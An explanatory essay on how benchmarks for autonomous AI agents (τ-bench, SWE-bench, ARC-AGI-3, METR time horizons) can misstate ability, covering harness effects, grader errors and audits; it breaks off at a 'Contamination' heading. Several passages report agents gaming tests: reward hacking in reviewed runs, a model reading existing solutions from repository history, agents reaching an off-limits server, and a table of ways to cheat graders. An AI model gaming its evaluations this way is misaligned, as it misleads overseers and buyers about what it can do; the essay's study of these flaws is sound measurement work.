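# Metrics for autonomous agents: how they fail and what would justify trust

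## What does a score say about an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools and taking many actions, with little or no human approval. For example, an agent told to move a flight booking to Thursday looks up the reservation, reads the fare rules, searches for seats, changes the record and charges a card, whereas a chatbot asked about flights only replies with text. Developers now deploy agents that write software, answer customers, do research and operate computer programs. The people who build, buy and regulate these agents want to know how good they are. A common way to find out is to run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether the agent succeeded at each one, and the result is usually a single percentage.

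Such a percentage counts verdicts, but readers mostly want to learn from it what the agent can do, or how it will behave once it has access to their own orders, code or money. Those conclusions need further premises, which are easier to see after following a single run from start to finish.

### The parts of an agent

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model and the scaffolding software that equips it with tools. The model only produces text, and the scaffold, which some sources call a harness, turns that text into action. The scaffold gives the model a list of available tools, detects its requests to use them, runs the corresponding programs, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the work ends. It also stores any memory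 the agent keeps between steps.

A test of an agent therefore evaluates the model and the scaffold working together, never the model alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states this in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

### A run in a simulated shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service in two settings, an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can look up or change records only through fifteen small programs, called tools. The agent must also follow a written policy, which includes a rule that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction the agent never sees.

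In one task the customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. (The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief.)

A good run goes roughly like this. The customer model writes an opening request. The agent calls a lookup tool and gets back the order, which lists the bottle at 54.04. The agent finds that the policy doesn't allow both the return and the exchange, works out that the exchange would save 41.64, and gives the customer the two figures. The customer picks the return and confirms it when the agent asks. The agent then calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the card to refund. That call runs ordinary Python code that changes the order's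 status to "return requested". The customer model sends a stop signal and the run ends.

The trajectory is the step-by-step record of all this, including messages and tool calls. The outcome, or final state, is what the run leaves in the database. The two may not match. Anthropic points out that an agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

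A grader is the procedure that turns a run into a score. It can be a piece of code, another model acting as judge, or a person. The τ-bench grader is code, and it ignores most of the trajectory. It computes

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the benchmark's makers specified in advance, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise each is 0, so the run earns a 1 only if both conditions hold. The agent may look up whatever it likes and word its messages as it pleases, but any database change other than the single return brings a zero. The benchmark's headline score is the average of $r$ over all tasks, of which the shop has 115 and the airline 50.

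Grading of this sort is fast and needs no human judgement during the test, because Yao and colleagues applied that judgement beforehand. They rewrote each customer's instruction until only one final database could satisfy it under the policy, and they ran every shop task more than 40 times with an early agent to find the ambiguous ones. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms setting in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for such conversations. This is closer to technical support, where the caller has to do some of the work.

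### A run in a code repository

SWE-bench applies the same structure to software repair. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept 2,294 in which a developer had resolved a reported problem and changed the project's tests. For each one, the system under test receives the report, known as an issue, and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, which averages about 438,000 lines. The system must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The developers' own patches average about 33 lines.

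The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. At least one of these tests failed before the developer's repair and passed after it, so it shows whether the patch fixes the fault. Other tests, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken anything that already worked. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

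Early results on SWE-bench show how much a score depends on what surrounds the model. In the tests by Jimenez and colleagues, software selected some files and the model wrote a patch from them, so the system was not an agent in the present sense. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a text-search program chose the files. It resolved 4.8% when the only change was that the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human repair had edited.

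Most scores reported recently are for SWE-bench Verified. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes it as a revision that OpenAI made with the SWE-bench team because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or overly specific tests. Anthropic reports that models have passed 80% on it. But the task set and the scaffolds have both changed since 2023, so the rise from 2% to 80% does not measure how much the models alone improved.

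### From "60%" to a claim about ability

Suppose an agent scores 60% on the retail tasks of τ-bench, with one attempt at each. This means only that the grader returned a 1 on 69 of the 115 tasks. Anyone who uses that score to decide whether to deploy the agent is inferring that it completed those 69 tasks, that completing them required the ability they are meant to test, and that the agent will show the same ability in actual use.

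Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, named the conditions that the inference needs in order to get as far as ability. On their account an evaluation is rigorous if and only if both of these equivalences hold:

$$\text{ability} \iff \text{task done} \iff \text{positive verdict}$$

The equivalence on the right is *outcome validity*, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. The equivalence on the left is *task validity*, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Task validity is somewhat less clear-cut for real agents, which can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, but the definition is clear enough as a standard for benchmark design.

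Outcome validity can fail in two ways. A grader can accept wrong work, which is a false pass, or reject correct work, which is a false fail. SWE-bench Verified can produce a false pass because it marks a patch "resolved" when the tests pass, even if the patch mishandles an unusual input that no test covers. False passes and false fails can also offset each other, so the errors may not show in the total. A total of 69 passes could come from 69 finished tasks, from 60 finished tasks and nine false passes, or from 75 finished tasks and six false fails.

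Yao and colleagues noticed a gap of this kind in their own grader. An agent that sends back Mei Davis's bottle without first asking her to confirm breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database exactly as it should be. They therefore call a score of 1 a possibly necessary but not sufficient condition of success. It may not even be necessary. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a τ²-bench flight-booking task and failed the task as written, although in Anthropic's view it had found the customer a better solution. An airline might disagree, and better grading code would not settle the dispute, because it would be about what the task was.

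The standard example of broken task validity comes from τ-bench's airline tasks. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. But an agent that sends empty replies and calls no tools also leaves the database unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that it passes. One could equally blame the grader for passing an agent that never answered the customer, but Zhu and colleagues blame the task because an agent could pass it without the ability being tested. Either way, a correct final database doesn't show whether the agent understands ticketing.

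Task validity fails in the opposite direction when a capable agent has no fair chance of passing. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software rather than a lack of capability. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell those failures from the rest.

A claim about an agent's ability also covers tasks that aren't on the list. The task about Mei Davis's water bottle matters as an example of returns and exchanges in general. If the 115 shop tasks were a random sample of all such requests, sampling error alone would give the 60% score a 95% margin of about nine percentage points either way. For the 50 airline tasks, the margin would be nearly fourteen points. Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand for a deliberately simplified shop, so the true uncertainty about how the agent would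 do with real customers is probably larger.

### From ability to behaviour in use

Task validity and outcome validity concern only what an agent is able to do, so a benchmark could have both and still not show what the agent will do once deployed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which human control of AI systems could fail, points out that a system's ability to complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. The deployed agent may also have permissions and components that the test did not include. Some faults appear only in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example, and describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking standardisation.

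Reliability here means how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, as distinct from its average success rate. Researchers at Princeton University argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft government guidance on benchmarks, that current evaluations measure the average almost exclusively. An average gives every failure the same weight, so returning an answer in the wrong format counts the same as deleting a company's live database.

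### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent. Trustworthiness is whether that reliance is warranted. Either can exist without the other. A shop owner may let a careless agent issue refunds overnight because its demonstration went well, and a programmer may recheck every line from an agent whose patches have been sound for a year.

Few people who rely on an agent can observe its trustworthiness directly, so they need metrics. El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation as the mechanism that lets people place "justified trust" in AI systems. On that view, a good metric leads people to trust an agent as much as it deserves, which sometimes means trusting it less. A metric that makes people equally confident in sound and unsound agents fails at this, even if the evaluators calculated it correctly.

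How much an agent should be relied on depends on how it is used. The Princeton researchers observe that 90% accuracy may be suitable where a person stays involved but inadequate where the agent acts alone. If that accuracy carried over to a thousand real requests, the agent would make about a hundred mistakes with or without a reviewer, but a reviewer would have a chance to catch them before they reached a customer's account. NIST's framework for managing AI risk, which the Princeton comment cites, treats validity and reliability as the basis of trustworthiness. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions. A benchmark percentage alone doesn't specify a period or conditions of use.

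In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of the draft guidance, NIST describes benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that cannot meet every evaluation objective. It adds that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". NIST counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. A buyer who receives only a percentage score has to rely on the evaluator's word about the tasks, the grader and whether the test suits the intended use.

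## Why is an agent harder to evaluate than a model that answers questions?

Testing a model that answers questions is relatively simple. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of 198 difficult science questions, gives the model a question, four possible answers and an instruction on how to reply. A short program then finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the key. Even this setup varies. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, lists four software packages that word the instruction differently and mostly use different default settings for randomness. When Epoch AI tried various combinations on one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though with only 198 questions that spread was not statistically significant.

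Only the opening request is fixed in an agent test. What the agent sees after that depends on its own actions, the software around it and sometimes a simulated person, and each of these can change the score.

### Many acceptable results

Someone who asks an agent to move a flight to Thursday may be happy with any of several flights and dozens of seats. An answer key would have to accept every booking the customer would accept and reject all the others. τ-bench avoids this problem by making its customers' requests so specific that only one final database is correct, and SWE-bench avoids it by accepting any patch that passes the tests. Where neither method works, evaluators need a judge. Human experts are slow and costly, and El Filali and Bedar point out that a model acting as judge introduces its own biases into the score.

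Agents are arguably easier to grade than prose, because a grader can run an agent's patch and observe the result without judging how the agent wrote it. An essay or a summary also has many acceptable versions, but nobody can run it to see whether it works. Evaluators often score summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. El Filali and Bedar note that a high ROUGE score guarantees only this overlap, not factual accuracy.

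This argument is right about tasks whose whole purpose is a testable result. It is weaker when a test covers only part of what the client wanted. A test can establish that a function returns the correct number, but a maintainer may still reject the code as unreadable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of having a program score it.

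### Errors that carry forward

A wrong answer to the third question of an exam leaves the fourth question as it was. An agent that looks up the wrong order at its third step will base every later step on that order. Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that it can never undo a mistake. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

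If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and any error fails the task, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they can notice and repair their mistakes, as when a coding agent revises its patch after a test fails. They can't repair an irreversible mistake this way, such as a payment to the wrong account.

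Grading only the final result hides where a run went wrong. An agent that misreads an order number at the second step gets the same score of zero as one that does everything correctly until the last step. The late steps of a long task also receive little testing, because many runs have already gone wrong by then.

This kind of difficulty comes from steps that depend on each other rather than from the amount of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only given the earlier ones.

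### Environments, simulated customers and cost

An agent needs a working computer system to act on, and evaluators have trouble keeping one working. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 484 run properly on Epoch AI's own machines. If an agent solves 334 of 477 problems, its score is 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%.

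When an agent can use the web, evaluators don't control everything it sees. It may come across a site that has republished the benchmark's problems, so evaluators have to keep adding to a list of blocked sites.

Epoch AI reports that τ-bench scores can also vary considerably with the choice of model that plays the customer. The agent has only the information the customer gives it. If the model playing Mei Davis omits that she wants whichever option saves more money, a competent agent may process the exchange instead of the return and score zero. A human customer would be more realistic, but would cost more and never repeat a conversation exactly.

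Longer runs also cost more, and the cost can grow faster than the number of steps. Before each action the model typically reads the history of the run so far. If every step adds the same amount of text $c$, then over $n$ steps the model reads

$$c(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

so a run with twice as many steps requires about four times as much reading. Scaffolds that shorten the history, and providers that charge less for repeated text, reduce the bill.

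Evaluators need to repeat agent tests because an agent's results vary from run to run, but expense limits how often they can. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. METR runs each task six times, for roughly a thousand runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which was the source of the dispute over METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

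### The model, the scaffold and the provider

The scaffold controls the model's tools, instructions and memory, so changing it can change the score. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Across both models and three scaffolds, scores ranged from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Differences this large can reverse the order of two models in a ranking.

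Evaluators therefore have to choose a scaffold based on what they want to learn. A shared, simple scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent gives a fairer comparison between models, while a developer's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, gives a better idea of the most a model can do. Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model encourages tuning to the benchmark and makes direct comparison harder. Changes to a scaffold also make it harder to compare scores over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, so a rise in scores across that date may be partly due to the upgrade.

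Many evaluators also depend on a provider, a company that runs the model on its computers and sells access to it. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers while keeping everything else constant. The Decoder reports that one of them, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% through the best providers and below 40% through the worst. Some providers lowered scores by refusing requests because of rate limits, returning empty or truncated replies, or allowing shorter replies than they advertised. The intermediary that sent requests to Amazon Bedrock did not pass on the setting for reasoning effort, so one model performed the same at all three levels. In this experiment Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after repeated attempts as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published scores, so the gaps are wider than a careful evaluator would report.

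These faults affect question-answering tests too, but an agent makes many requests in a single run. If 1% of requests fail and the scaffold doesn't retry them, a run of 50 requests has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one failure. MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one that many evaluators use. MiniMax has a reason to publicise the higher score, but an outsider who used the standard interface would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

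### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, on the same restricted set of games.

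The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can carry from one move to the next. On the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and must decide which notes to keep, so the 62.7% result measures how Astra compares with other companies' models under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories (compaction), so the 99.9% result measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

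ARC Prize took each headline figure from the best reasoning effort setting for that harness, which differed between the two. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the other harness. At high effort, it scored 99.9% and 54.8%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The test also cost less with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

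OpenAI had already described the mechanism for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

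OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because it trains and deploys its models with them. It also sells the interface that provides them, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the recommendation too. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a company choosing an agent if it will run the model with the same memory features, while a comparison between developers requires the shared interface. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

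Without harness labels, readers can compare the wrong scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large gain over Sol.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

A percentage also doesn't measure how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizon does, by using the time a skilled person needs as the measure of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

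METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In simplified form the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the predicted chance is one half. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That didn't make every two-hour task a coin toss. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

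To estimate $h$, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than $h$. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that an agent which solves some of the hardest tasks leaves METR with little evidence for an upper limit. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so solving one more or one fewer changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. The uncertainty was already large below 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

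Writing more long tasks would help, but each one needs a figure for how long it takes a person. Three successful attempts at each of a hundred 16-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, before counting failed attempts. Cotra, who works at METR, says that the times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress was less sensitive, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variation.

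The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

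Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that agents have exhausted the suite only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95% success. The curve partly supports him. With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR has more tasks of that length. But METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

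METR has since extended the suite, and published the new results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The additions extend the top of METR's scale, but estimated human times carry the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler examined.

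### Realism against control

Evaluators could avoid many of these difficulties by giving agents short, closed tasks with fixed tools, but they would learn less about how agents handle the work people want them to do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages of benchmark design. Each stage makes a test more lifelike and gives the evaluator more to verify. The stages overlap in time, and one benchmark may combine several.

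| Stage | What it adds | How an agent could score without the intended ability | What evaluators need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed datasets | Repeatable questions | Recall or find the published answers | Where the answers have appeared |
| Emulators | Scripted interaction and open-ended behaviour | Steer the judge or the simulated user | Accuracy of the judge |
| Sandboxes | Tools and feedback in a controlled setting | Work out how the test generates its tasks | Random variation in the hidden rules |
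| Containers | Whole code repositories and system state | Reach the grader's files or alter its state | Isolation of the grader, and the submitted work itself |
| Live or adaptive tests | Changing tasks and repeated feedback | Use the feedback to reconstruct the answer | Repeated audits by people trying to cheat the test |

In software repair tests, making the agent's container more realistic can also expose the answers. Programmers normally have a project's version history, so supplying it makes the task more realistic. But according to The Decoder, in a SWE-bench test of the model IQuest-Coder, that history included later changes, and the model read the existing solutions there. Evaluators can prevent this by removing the later changes, but they first have to notice the problem.

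Giving an agent more freedom can also make comparisons with people harder to interpret. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no code interpreter.

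Most designers of agent benchmarks have favoured controlled tasks. ARC Prize says that its games, with their deterministic rules and closed goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program could check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which include that no task involves other autonomous agents and that few require careful use of a limited resource. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

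The tasks in METR's November update are more realistic. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. No program can decide whether such a design is useful, so METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none of them useful. That verdict is close to what a research organisation would want to know before giving such work to an agent. But other researchers might have scored the designs differently, and an outsider can't repeat METR's scoring the way they can rerun a test.

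## How do faulty tasks and graders misstate what an agent did?

False passes and false fails occur even when no agent deliberately exploits the grader. Their effect on a score depends on how often the grader makes each kind of mistake.

### The arithmetic of a faulty grader

Suppose an agent really completes a share $p$ of its tasks. The grader accepts wrong work at rate $a$ and rejects correct work at rate $b$. The observed score $q$ is then

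$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

where the first term is correct work that passes and the second is false passes. Take an agent that completes 40 tasks out of 100, with $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.10$. The grader passes 36 of the 40 completed tasks and 12 of the 60 others, so the agent scores 48%, and a quarter of its passes are false.

A second agent completes 45% of the tasks. The grader still rejects 10% of its correct work but accepts only 2% of its wrong work, so it scores 41.6%. That is more than six points below the first agent, even though the second agent completes more tasks.

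The same grader can have a different $a$ for each agent because $a$ also depends on how the work is wrong. One agent's bad patches may fix the reported example but miss a similar case that the tests don't cover, while another's crash immediately. If both agents had the same error rates, the better agent would still score higher, because the formula rearranges to $q = a + p(1-a-b)$, which rises with $p$ as long as $a + b$ is below 1. The measured gap would still be smaller than the true one. With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.10$, a true difference of five points would be measured as 3.5.

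Solving for $p$ gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect disease tests:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

For the first agent this is $(0.48-0.20)/0.70 = 0.40$, which is the true rate. The correction requires $a + b < 1$ and measurements of both rates for this agent on a representative sample of these tasks. Using another agent's rates can increase the error. An evaluator who applied the second agent's 2% to the first agent would change its score from 48% to 52%, moving it further from the true 40%.

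In practice, reviewers usually start from the verdicts and check some of the passes or some of the failures. If a share $f$ of passes and a share $g$ of failures are wrong, then

$$p = q(1-f) + (1-q)g$$

In the first example, $f$ is 25% and $g$ is 4 out of 52, or 7.7%, which again gives 40%. Checking only passes can lower a score but never raise it, and checking only failures has the opposite effect. This explains much of the apparent disagreement about SWE-bench, where different teams checked different verdicts.

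### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues turned their definitions of task validity and outcome validity into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Some items cover the tasks, including whether the test software clears leftover data between runs and keeps the answers out of the agent's reach. Others cover the grader, including whether a text match handles the word "not" correctly. A third group covers what the benchmark's makers report. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

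An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks on τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. The do-nothing agent passes only 6% of the shop tasks, because far fewer of them call for a refusal. An agent that pasted the entire database into its reply would pass a few more tasks, since the grader ignores extra text.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of faults in other benchmarks:

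| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Text matching ignored irrelevant extra content; a model judge accepted empty replies on some tasks | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader took the presence of a command as proof that it had run | About 33 points too high |
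| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (operating a browser) | Websites changed, so the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed | 28 points too low for one agent |

An easy mistake in CVE-Bench's grader let agents pass without a working attack. In one kind of attack, the attacker adds a command to a database query that tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is right. The attacker then times the reply to check the guess. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, but a command can appear in the log without ever running. The researchers also noticed that agents were passing another kind of attack with suspicious consistency. The agents could directly reach a server that was supposed to be off limits over the test network, and closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

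The OSWorld figure, an underestimate of 28 points, is better read as an upper limit. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, or 28%, so the underestimate would be that large only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

"Seven out of ten" counts benchmarks with at least one flaw, and the table shows how much the consequences of those flaws differ. A checklist can also miss flaws. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for having solvable tasks because each came with a real repair by the project's developers. The repair shows that at least one patch passes the tests, but a different, equally good patch might still fail. Such failures turned out to be the benchmark's main weakness on hard tasks.

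Several of these benchmarks now have repaired versions. Zhu and colleagues fixed the two CVE-Bench faults themselves. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes τ²-bench as a follow-up that fixes quality problems in τ-bench, and WebArena Verified as a re-release for which pairs of people independently labelled the tasks for ambiguity. OSWorld-Verified, a revised release of OSWorld, still rejects some correct work.

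### Wrong patches that pass on SWE-bench

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own repairs, not to catch every possible mistake. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches that had passed these tests. They used GPT-4o to write additional tests, then ran them on the developers' repairs and on every agent patch that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the developers' repair, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

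In one task, an agent must make a plotting library's curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test covers only data with gaps in both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that passed this test but stopped with an error when only x had a gap, which is common in real data.

Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. They also found that the program that reads the test results could mistake a comment for the name of a test when a result ran over two lines. This had corrupted the list of required tests for 54% of the tasks in Verified, though most of these errors did not affect the verdicts. Fixing both problems changed 169 patches on Verified and 176 on Lite from pass to fail.

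Most agents lost only a point or two, but their scores were so close that this was enough to reorder them. The corrections changed 18 of 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24.4%). At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent had led an agent called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. On Lite, unequal false-pass rates had reversed the order of two agents built on GPT-4o. CodeShellTester had led AutoCodeRover by 31.33% to 30.67%, but trailed it by 29.67% to 30.00% after the corrections.

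The method works only on tasks that at least one agent had passed, so it can't find thin tests on the rest. Adding tests can also create the opposite error. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, warn that a new test that only the developers' own repair can pass makes a task harder or even impossible. The manual review by Yu and colleagues offers some protection against this, but anyone who adds tests to lower $a$ should check how this affects $b$.

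### Correct patches that fail

Brand and Denain estimated in a June 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, an error rate they called relatively low. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, looking for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests, and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised the figure to 10%.

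OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tasks, but reached a much harsher conclusion in February 2026. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and a further team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious problems in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

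The most common problem, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before the tests begin. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered work beyond the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

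The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose those tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Even a good model is likely to fail a task that rejects correct patches, so the sample contains a disproportionate share of faulty tasks. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. That is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate, partly because OpenAI's reviewers examined more of the hard tasks and faulted a larger share of them.

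The way OpenAI chose its sample also determined which errors it could find. The faults the audit found mostly cause false fails, which make models look worse than they are. If a task's tests were so weak that bad patches passed, o3 would have appeared to solve it, and OpenAI would have left it out of the sample. So the audit does not contradict Yu and colleagues' work on false passes, and it gives no reason to think that SWE-bench Verified scores are too low overall.

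### Contamination

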